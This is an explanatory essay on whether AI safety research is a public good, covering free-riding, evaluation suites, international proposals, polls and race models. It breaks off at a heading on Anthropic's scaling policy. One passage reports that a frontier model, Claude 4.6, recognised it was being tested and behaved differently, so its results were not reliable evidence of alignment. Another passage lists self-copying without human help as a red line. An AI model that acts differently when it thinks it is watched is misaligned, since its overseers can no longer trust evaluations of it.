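# AI safety research as a public good, and the objections from cost, timing and delay

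## What is a public good, and what counts as AI safety research?

AI safety research is work to find out how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm, to prevent that harm, and to test whether the prevention works. Much of what it produces is knowledge, such as a way to detect that an AI system is hiding what it can do. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is impractical to stop anyone from using it. They expect private buyers to pay for too little of it. Some researchers and officials now describe AI safety as a public good.

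### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Sally cannot eat a grain of rice that Bob has eaten, but both can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people who have not paid from using it. A landowner can fence a field and call on the courts to enforce the boundary, but a householder who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it.

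Together the two properties give four kinds of good:

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common good: fish in the sea |
| Non-rivalrous | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: a streetlight |

Whether a good is public in this sense does not depend on who supplies it. A government can sell electricity, which is a private good, and a householder can put up a streetlight, which is a public good.

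Paul Samuelson, an American economist, usually gets the credit for the modern theory of public goods. His founding article of 1954 was two and a half pages long, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. It called these goods "collective consumption goods" and defined them by non-rivalry alone, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, by Desmarais-Tremblay, traces the definition that adds a second property, non-excludability, to Richard Musgrave, who first used it in 1969. It traces the four-way table that classifies goods by both properties to a 1973 book by Richard and Peggy Musgrave. Non-excludability matters in practice because a seller who cannot exclude anyone cannot collect payment. Even when exclusion is possible, it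 is wasteful if the good is non-rivalrous, because the people shut out could have used it without taking anything from others.

Few goods are perfectly non-rival and non-excludable. Hindriks and Myles point out in their textbook chapter *Public Goods* that parks and roads get crowded, and that a broadcaster can scramble a television signal. Law and technology also change which goods are public. A patent, for example, makes an idea excludable for a time. A distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is especially useful for research. The idea of a steam engine is a public good, but the owner of a particular steam engine can keep others from using it.

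### How much of a public good is enough?

With bread, each buyer keeps buying until one more loaf is worth no more to that buyer than its price. A streetlight is different because it reaches the whole street at once, so its value is the total of what it is worth to each household. Samuelson's condition follows from this. A society should go on providing a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit, meaning the benefit of one more unit, equals the marginal cost, meaning the cost of that unit. For n people:

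MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the most that person 1 would give up to have one more unit, and so on for the others, and MC is what the unit costs. If the left side is larger, the group could pay for another unit by charging each person slightly less than it is worth to them, and everyone would be better off. If the left side is smaller, cutting a unit saves more than people lose. When the two sides are equal, no such improvement is possible.

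On a hypothetical street of ten households, each street lamp costs $300. The first lamp is worth $60 to each household, a second $40 and a third $20. Together, the households value them at $600, $400 and $200, so the street should have two. Yet no household would buy even one on its own, because it would pay $300 for a lamp worth only $60 to it.

The condition is hard to apply because nobody can observe the marginal benefits. If a government taxed people according to how much they said they valued a streetlight, they would have a reason to understate it. Voting does not solve this either. Hindriks and Myles show that when everyone pays an equal share, a majority vote gives the amount that the median voter wants, which is efficient only if that voter's marginal benefit happens to equal the average. Protection from a kind of accident that has not yet happened is even harder to value, because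 people have much less experience to draw on than they do with streetlights.

### Free-riding and the five companies

Free-riding means benefiting from something that others paid for without contributing to it. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, the first clear account in English is in a 1939 footnote by Musgrave. An earlier writer had dismissed people who use public services but don't want to pay for them as a "pathological group". Musgrave asked what would happen if everybody behaved that way.

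Suppose there are five AI companies, and each can spend $1 on safety research whose results all five can use. Each dollar brings every company $0.40 of benefit, perhaps through fewer accidents and fewer frightened customers. The group receives 5 × $0.40 = $2 for a dollar. The company that spent it gets back $0.40 and is $0.60 out of pocket. What a company ends up with depends on how many of the others spend:

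| Other companies that spend | Net result if this company spends | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$0.60 | $0.00 |
| 1 | −$0.20 | $0.40 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $1.60 |

In every row, the company is $0.60 better off if it keeps its dollar. A company that considers only its own return will therefore not spend, whatever it expects its rivals to do. All five companies reason this way and gain nothing, although each would have gained $1 if all had spent. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The marginal benefits add up to $2 and the marginal cost is $1, so by Samuelson's condition the companies are spending too little. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this reasoning to real companies, countries and research institutes.

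The figures are invented, and the outcome depends on the $0.40. If a dollar of research returned more than a dollar to the company that spent it, that company would fund the research and the other four would benefit without paying. Real people also free-ride less than the arithmetic suggests. In a standard laboratory game, ten students receive €10 each and put as much as they like into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each student gets back only €0.20 of every euro they put in, so a purely self-interested student would put in nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions in such games tend to lie between 40% and 60% of the best outcome for the group. They fall as the game is repeated, though not to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face. Experiments with students are weak evidence about companies with shareholders,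 but they are a reason to treat "none spends" as a tendency rather than a law.

So far the example counts only benefits to the companies. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, lists externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. Suppose each dollar of safety research also brings $3 of benefit to outsiders, such as people whom criminals would otherwise have defrauded using AI. The dollar is now worth $5 to everyone together but still only $0.40 to the company that spends it, so the gap has grown from $1.60 to $4.60.

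An agreement among the companies would not close this wider gap. A less useful project might return $0.15 to each company and $3 to outsiders for every dollar spent. Even if the five companies trusted each other completely and shared the cost fairly, they would turn it down, because each dollar would return only $0.75 to them as a group. Counting the outsiders, they would be turning down a return of $3.75. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, gives a real example of harm to people outside the company. When someone uses an AI system to make fake sexual images of a person, the victim bears the psychological and social harm.

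### What AI safety researchers work on

An AI model is a computer program. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer can therefore build a very capable system without being able to explain why it gave a particular answer or predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

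Safety research addresses that problem and the ways people may misuse such systems. Alignment research looks for ways to make an AI system act as people intend. Interpretability research examines the inside of a model to find out why it behaves as it does. Evaluations test what a system can do, how it tends to behave and what harm could follow. Safeguards against misuse make it harder to use a system for purposes such as fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development.

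The different kinds of safety research compensate for one another's weaknesses. An evaluation usually observes only behaviour, and some frontier AI systems (the most capable at a given time) have begun to recognise tests and behave differently in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6, the model's output referred so often to the possibility of a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. Examining the model's internal workings might get round this problem, but Barez and colleagues think it is not yet clear that current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

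The balance of the field has changed quickly. In a count of published papers, *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Over the same period, work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from about 18% to under 1%. Shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, but the direction is clear enough. The change followed the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers products to attack and protect.

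Some safety research does not involve AI models. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers assessing a system's risks, building it, and controlling it once it is in use. In 2026 the agenda had a separate heading for societal resilience, which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software faster, but it left out policy research.

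AI safety research aims for AI that is "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", in the words of Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, whereas capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Some work serves both aims. For example, developers commonly train a model on human ratings of its answers, which can make a chatbot both less harmful and more useful.

### Research, safety measures and pauses

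People who argue about "AI safety" may have different activities in mind, with different costs. For example, a researcher who works out how to recognise requests for help with a biological weapon, and publishes the method, is doing research. Somebody has to pay for salaries and computing time, but no product has to wait for the result, and any number of companies can use it.

A company that builds the method into a filter on its own chatbot has taken a safety measure. Each use of the chatbot then costs the company more, because the filter needs extra computing power, and the filter may annoy a biology student by blocking a harmless question. The usual name for the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer is the alignment tax. The filter resembles the particular steam engine because it does nothing for the users of a rival's chatbot, although it may well protect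 outsiders from an attack.

A government could also forbid the chatbot's deployment, meaning its release for people to use, until the filter passes a test. The main drawback would then be delay, which would hurt the company's sales and everyone who would have found the chatbot useful. The developer could still work on its next product. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, goes further by restricting development itself.

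Any of these can happen without the others. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them. They consider the science for dealing with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse comparatively mature, and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. More research would do little to remove that obstacle. A legislature can also require a test that nobody yet knows how to run reliably. And some rules don't hold products back. California's law SB 53, for example, requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents.

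In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that the companies added safeguards and released the models instead of holding them back until researchers had a clearer answer.

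## Is AI safety research a public good, and whose interests does it protect?

Safety work takes in published papers, secret filters and the working hours of researchers, which differ in both rivalry and excludability:

| Item | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment method | No | No | Public good |
| Evaluation suite with public questions | Partly, because training on it spoils it for others | No | Between a public and a common good |
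| Evaluation suite with secret questions | Barely | Yes | Club good |
| Unpublished safeguard | No | Yes | Club good |
| Researchers' time and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Low risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

A published alignment method is a public good because one developer can use it to train a model without preventing others from doing the same. Blomquist and colleagues note that AI safety researchers have usually posted their papers and code openly. But free access doesn't guarantee use, because researchers at a university without large computers may read about a training method they can't afford to try.

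Evaluation suites are harder to classify. A suite is a set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. If its makers publish the questions, anybody can test a model with them, but the questions can also end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers may score well without deserving to. A developer that trains on the suite uses up some of its value for everyone else, as a trawler does with fish. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a model's score s like this:

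s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality (its capability or safety), ξ is a predictable bias, for example from leaked questions, ε is random error, and B is the validity of the suite. The variance of the random part is proportional to 1/B², so halving the validity quadruples that variance. Validity falls when questions leak. It also falls as models improve, because a question that every frontier model answers correctly doesn't help distinguish between those models. Replacing such questions gets increasingly expensive because few experts can write ones that are hard enough.

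A company that builds a test suite captures only part of its value to society. If it captured a fifth, it would stop investing when one more dollar would still bring society $5 of benefit. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or quasi-public funding, with secret questions, open procedures and independent oversight. Most of their examples are capability tests, but a leak would spoil a safety test in much the same way. Restricting access to the questions therefore preserves the good rather than wasting it, and everyone can still read the scores.

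Suppose a company finds a better way to detect requests for help with a biological weapon and keeps the method secret. A rival could use the method without leaving less for the company, but has no access to it, so the method is a club good with one member. The secrecy may be justified, because an attacker could also learn from the design. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could share the main safety principles and withhold the sensitive details.

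Researchers and computing power are private goods. A chip testing one model cannot train another at the same time, and an employer can hire a researcher away from a competitor. The results of safety research may be free to everyone, but its funders must buy these inputs at market prices.

AI safety research aims to lower the risk of catastrophe, and that lower risk is a public good in the full sense. If a safeguard prevents an engineered pandemic, it also protects people who paid nothing towards it, and their protection doesn't reduce anyone else's. Blomquist and colleagues treat this safety as the core good, and the methods, tests and standards as tools for providing it. The tools can be secret or scarce even though the safety is public. A government might therefore hoard a safety tool to keep a technological lead, even if sharing it would make everyone safer, including its own citizens.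 Some safety work has mainly local benefits. For example, making one country's power grid robust against AI failures chiefly helps the people who use that grid.

### Three layers and three ways of providing safety

Blomquist and 15 co-authors published their analysis in March 2025. They come from institutions that include the University of Oxford, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and they do not all endorse every point. They looked for an equivalent in AI policy to "clean air" in environmental policy, a simple name for what everyone needs. They concluded that no single idea was enough, and described three layers.

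The technical layer consists of safe and reliable AI systems, along with tools such as open-source tests and safety protocols. Unlike clean air, these need people to build and maintain them. Some of the tools also make AI systems more capable, which gives competing governments a reason not to share them.

The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. It becomes more valuable as more people contribute, but the experts who can apply it work in a few institutions and regions. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether this knowledge is itself a public good or a tool for providing safety, as medical knowledge is for public health.

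The institutional layer consists of rules, organisations and routines, such as a procedure for responding to an AI accident. One country can copy another's procedure without making it less effective for the first. The trained staff who carry it out are scarcer, and a person who works for one regulator is not available to another.

The analysis also distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts combine to provide a good. If q₁ to qₙ are the efforts of n countries or companies, the amount of the good is:

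- aggregate effort: q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ
- weakest link: the smallest of the q's
- single best shot: the largest of the q's

Suppose five countries' efforts rate 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale. The total is 28, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9. If the leading country improves from 9 to 10, the total and the best shot each rise by one, but the weakest link does not change. If the last country improves from 2 to 4, the weakest link doubles and the best shot stays at 9.

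Blomquist and colleagues' example of aggregate effort is many countries working together on standards for assessing AI safety. They compare this with the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals, which needed both the countries that made the chemicals and those that used them to take part. Without broad participation, developers could move to places with lighter rules.

Their weakest-link example is basic safety capability and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI. Disease surveillance works the same way, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest. A single-best-shot example could be a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. If one team found a way to do this for advanced AI, others could use the method.

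The weakest link need not be the poorest country. If only a frontier AI system could cause a certain kind of harm, the links are the few developers that can build one, and the weakest of them may be based in a rich country. Harms that an ordinary AI system can cause involve many more links.

### Why research and adoption need different policies

The idea of sorting AI safety in this way is older than the 2025 analysis. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, published an essay that borrowed a classification from the economist Scott Barrett. His book *Why Cooperate?* has five kinds of global public good: the three above, plus coordination, where countries only need to agree on a common standard, and mutual restraint, where they need to refrain from something. Three of the five bear most directly on AI safety:

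| | Single best effort | Weakest link | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the result depends on | The best single effort | The weakest individual effort | Countries not doing something |
| Barrett's example | Asteroid defence | Disease eradication | Not using nuclear weapons |
| Do countries need to share costs? | Yes, if they provide it together | In some cases | No |
| Is enforcement difficult? | Not normally | Yes, unless coordination is enough | Yes |

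For example, one laboratory can invent a vaccine for the whole world, and a second invention of the same vaccine adds little. But eradicating the disease depends on every country, because the virus can survive in a single one that does not vaccinate. A better laboratory will not help if that country lacks nurses and refrigerators.

AI safety research is like inventing a vaccine in that it can succeed even if some countries free-ride by contributing nothing. A funder's main tasks are to find promising teams, agree with other funders on who pays, and make sure the results reach everyone who needs them. Since nobody knows in advance which approach will work, it makes sense to back several.

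Adoption is more like eradication. If four developers use a new safeguard and a fifth does not, people who want to misuse AI can go to the fifth. Paying the best laboratory to improve the safeguard would not prevent this. The remedy depends on why the fifth developer holds out. If it lacks money or expertise, others can help it. If it expects to gain customers by leaving the safeguard out, a minimum standard with inspections and penalties is more likely to work.

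AI safety research only partly fits the model of a single best effort. A vaccine works in nearly everyone, but a safety method that works on one AI model may fail on another with a different design. Different methods also cover one another's weaknesses, so many moderate contributions may be worth more than one brilliant one. To that extent, the research is an aggregate effort, and free-riding does more damage.

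AI Impacts was fairly hopeful about the technical problem. It assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One government might then find it worthwhile to pay for the safety research without help from others, as it might with asteroid defence, but AI Impacts expected this only if countries were not racing each other. Blomquist and colleagues likewise think that a great power may have enough at stake to provide some safety whatever others do, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve itself. They warn that governments acting alone could also intensify a race. Companies now lead AI development, and their reasons for paying for safety research differ from a government's.

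The harder problem in the essay was political. A government with a superintelligent system could use it to benefit only its own country, or only its leaders' allies. Preventing this requires mutual restraint, which technical research cannot supply. The essay's model for this restraint was the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which had held since 1945 even in wars where using one would have brought a military advantage.

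### The Venice statement

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), names among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The participants' joint statement, which Gardels quotes at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, declared it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good" because the risks are global. This argument is about keeping the risk of catastrophe low, not about whether a particular method or test is open to everyone.

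The scientists recommended an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, such as registering advanced models. States could enforce common standards by making compliance a condition of access to their markets. In Barrett's terms, this policy addresses a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's protection depends on the state that does the least.

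They also wanted frontier developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves without human help or enabling people to build weapons of mass destruction. For the most capable systems, a government could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the risk of harm is low, before further training or deployment. Approval before deployment is a safety requirement, but a government that also requires it before further training could hold back development itself.

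The remaining recommendation was that global funds pay for independent research on safety and verification, with an eventual target equal to a third of AI research and development. Verification means checking that a developer or a state has done what it says. Some of this best-shot research would help with the weakest link, since a country is more likely to accept a rule if it can tell whether others are following it.

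Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the meeting, considered this the group's most substantive consensus so far. But the agreement was among scientists and did not bind China or any Western government.

Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice statement with three documents from the same year that use the phrase "public good" for different things. The Manhattan Declaration, by 21 researchers and policy specialists, treated scientific knowledge about AI as the main public good and promoted AI itself as one. A Chinese report for the World AI Conference in Shanghai emphasised the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included standards, knowledge and the capacity of poorer countries to develop AI. A government that wants cheaper access to AI and a scientist who fears human extinction could both support the phrase while wanting different policies.

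### Common danger, unequal costs

Hardly anyone would gain from human extinction, and few people want AI systems to escape human control altogether. The claim of a common interest is therefore strong for the gravest risks, but it is weaker for decisions about how much to give up for safety and when. An older person who hopes for a new medicine may accept more risk to get it sooner than a younger person would.

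The costs of AI and influence over it are also unequally shared. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar point out in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) that AI companies train their models on writing, art and software that millions of people produced. The companies stand to take a large share of the profits, while an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has no say in how the company uses it. Chan and colleagues propose a public trust that would license training data in return for a share of AI revenue. Safety research would not fix this inequality. Artists and shareholders may both want protection from an engineered pandemic and still disagree about who should own the gains from AI.

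Opinion polls offer some evidence of how widely people share the concern. *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most residents of six countries see AI as a threat to humanity"), a Russian-language news report from Vesti.az, reports the results of a September 2026 Politico poll in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. In every country, more people thought that AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce potential risks (45.1% to 50.8%) than favoured building more powerful models because of the benefits they could bring (30.6% to 39.8%). Among Donald Trump's voters, 44% wanted to slow down, while 40% thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if that meant extra risk.

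American polls also show concern in both parties. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

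Poll results depend on the wording of the question. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The majority was much larger than in the Politico poll, possibly because people can favour care without wanting AI to slow down.

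Survey questions about the pace of AI don't measure support for safety research, since a person could want both more research and faster AI. Support for safety requirements is a separate matter too. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found that majorities in both parties supported mandatory standards and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns on AI policy, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

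People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, expectations of AI's effect on society were most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* shows a similar pattern. In advanced economies, 38% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 37% thought the opposite, while in emerging economies half thought the benefits were greater.

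People worldwide are both hopeful and worried about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. In the same month, Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) described pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries, with concern about AI especially widespread in the richer ones. A policy that delayed AI everywhere would therefore delay the gains that many people expect from it, including people who have little influence over the companies that build it.

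### Objections to the public-good label

At present, the companies that build frontier AI and the governments that can regulate them are clearly the ones who should act on safety. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could blur this by spreading responsibility so widely that nobody acts on it.

Samuelson's condition gives the right amount of a public good but does not determine who should pay for it. Clean air is a public good, for example, but a law can still make a polluting factory pay for its own filters. Blomquist and colleagues also observe that countries often developed national safety rules before agreeing on international ones. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led first to improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. Starting with national rules would keep it clear which regulator is responsible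 for which developer. There is still a political danger that a company could call its safety research a public good and ask taxpayers to fund work that it ought to do on its own products.

Strict safety requirements could delay useful AI services in poorer countries or price local developers out of the market, even though richer countries created most of the risk. The same objection arose in climate negotiations, whose critics argue that powerful countries have used supposedly neutral rules to protect their own position. One reply is that everyone would eventually gain from safe and highly capable AI. Blomquist and colleagues find this insufficient because a country could lose the early benefits and a say in the rules while it waits.

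A better reply is to separate research from requirements. If rich countries pay for safety research and publish it, a poorer country gets the results without delaying anything. Requirements do impose costs, but they can differ between countries. The United Nations climate convention, for example, has a principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but have different duties. Richer countries also have a selfish reason to help pay for monitoring elsewhere, since weak safety in any country could harm them.

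Deepak P (2024) makes a different complaint in *AI Safety*, that the word "safe" can make harmful products look respectable. Suppose an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her race or gender. The software has not crashed or been hacked, so it might pass as safe. She may be unable to prove discrimination unless the system gives reasons for its decision. Deepak P calls for openness about a system's code, its training data, the objectives its makers set and the reasons for each decision, and finds hardly any of this in the official AI safety initiatives of late 2023. The article's other examples of AI that could do harm under a "safe" label include predictive policing and software that sets gig workers' pay.

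This is a stronger objection to those initiatives than to the research. Interpretability research could supply part of what the applicant needs to know. Blomquist and colleagues include bias and privacy violations in their account of AI safety and count tools that detect discriminatory patterns as safety work. Still, a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may discriminate against job applicants, and a buyer can't tell from the word "safe" alone which of the two problems the developer tested for. Developers and regulators could avoid some of the confusion by naming the harm and the test.

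Alignment research also does not settle whose values an AI system should follow when people want different things. A method that made a superintelligent system obey its owner perfectly would protect everyone from an accident, but it would also give a dictator an obedient tool.

People with opposed values can still agree that they don't want an AI system nobody controls, just as hostile governments can agree that they don't want an accidental nuclear war. Research on detecting deception or shutting down a faulty system serves that common interest without settling what AI should be for. The dispute over who directs a well-controlled system is a problem of mutual restraint, for which AI Impacts looked to treaties and norms. Countries would have to negotiate these, and American voters disagree about whether theirs should take part. According to Fox News (2026), 51% want the United States to coordinate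 AI regulation with other countries and 49% want it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favour coordination, and six in ten Republicans favour acting alone.

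## Would AI companies fund enough safety research on their own, and who else could?

AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety research. A bank won't buy a chatbot that reveals one customer's balance to another, so a developer that knows how to prevent such leaks can win the bank's business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, gave an early account of these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe pressures that make companies careful in most industries. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, or pay less for them. Accidents damage the maker's reputation, and people injured by a product may sue or persuade a government to regulate the whole industry.

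If markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm to expect from each product, these pressures would lead companies to spend the right amount on safety. Askell and colleagues regard a company driven only by profit as a kind of worst case, because the people who run AI companies or work for them often care what their products do to others.

Competition for staff may help too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. This is his account of his own company, but a rival short of researchers would have good reason to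 respond this way. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has also said Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months.

### Where the incentives fail

Many people whom an AI system could harm are not its customers. When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, defendants may be jailed because of its errors. The *International AI Safety Report* gives fake sexual images as an example of market failure, and the victims usually have no contract with the company whose system made the images. Companies sometimes admit the problem. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which asked for regulation of facial recognition because a company acting alone might not recover the cost of preventing misuse.

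Customers may also be unable to tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one, much as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor method if one of the accidents is a catastrophe. The developer may not know whether its system is safe either. If it wrongly believes that it is, it will spend too little on safety research, even if it would gladly pay to prevent the harm.

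Companies also have too little incentive to prevent losses larger than their assets. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It would turn down research that removed the risk for $300 million a year, even though the research would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the accident killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages.

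Copying by rivals weakens the incentive for research in particular, because competitors can use a published method without paying for the years of work behind it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the industry provides too little research partly because of these spillovers and partly because of the high initial cost. Amodei counts the same copying as a benefit, because Anthropic's discoveries can then make other companies' models safer. They can both be right, since copying spreads the benefits of a discovery but reduces what the discoverer can earn from it.

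### One provider and several firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much safety profit-seeking companies would pay for. One company, the provider, supplies a language model to several competing firms that build it into their products. The firms might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. The provider does not, but it can charge more for a safer model. The companies act in this order:

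1. The provider enters the market and chooses how much safety training to give the model, measured by the number of training examples, n.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training of its own to add, k.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Each company looks ahead to the later steps when it chooses. What it costs a firm to produce one unit, including the cost of accidents, is

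c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

N is the effective amount of safety training. The provider's examples count as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, because general examples are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own business. The constant a is the cost of a unit with a perfectly trained model, b scales the cost of the remaining accidents, and β is the rate at which training reduces them. If β is 0.5, then 100 effective examples leave an accident cost of b/10. Halving that cost takes 400 effective examples, and halving it again takes 1,600.

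The firms do more safety training than would maximise the whole industry's profits. A travel agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from other agencies, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 0.5, the formulas give about 76% more effective training than would maximise industry profits.

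That level of safety research is not necessarily too high for the public. Tsoy calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", which is profits plus what customers gain from the products. Firms with very similar products may exceed this level too, but those in the five-firm example fall short of it. Market welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to customers, so the best level for the public may be higher still.

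The provider, on the other hand, may invest too little. Its training makes every firm's product safer, but it is paid only through the fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription and has a ρ of 0.5. As long as the firms also do some training themselves, it will use only a quarter of the number of training examples that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain as a group by paying for more training, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has decided how much to do.

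Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. The main version of the model also has one provider, which faces no liability, and no firm gains enough from AI to drive the others out of business. The companies in the model apply known methods to their own products, so they mostly buy safety measures rather than research. The results are a reason to expect competing businesses to work on making chatbots less misleading. They are little evidence about whether anyone will pay to prevent an engineered pandemic, though the provider's position resembles that of a company whose safety research helps a whole industry.

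### How a race changes the incentives

Testing a product delays its release. If being first brings much larger rewards than being second, a company may cut back on safety to release sooner, and its rivals may do the same to keep up. Askell and colleagues point out that the companies could all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

Drug companies also want to be first, yet they test their products for years. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety in that industry. They also acknowledge that being first may not matter so much in AI. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and often do better.

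In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race can reduce safety even when a disaster would ruin every competitor. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the model as follows. Each company has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so a company's speed is c − s. The fastest company wins, and its safety level determines the chance of disaster for everyone. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, losing without a disaster is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The number e, called enmity, is how bad it is for a company to see a rival win, with 1 being as bad as a disaster.

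Suppose the leader's capability exceeds its closest rival's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The rival will stay behind as long as this is at least as much as it could get by overtaking, so the safest the leader can afford to be is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

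With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises that chance to 87.5%, while halving the enmity instead lowers it from 75% to 50%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why safety suffers most when the race is close and the companies hate to lose.

### Anthropic loosens its scaling policy

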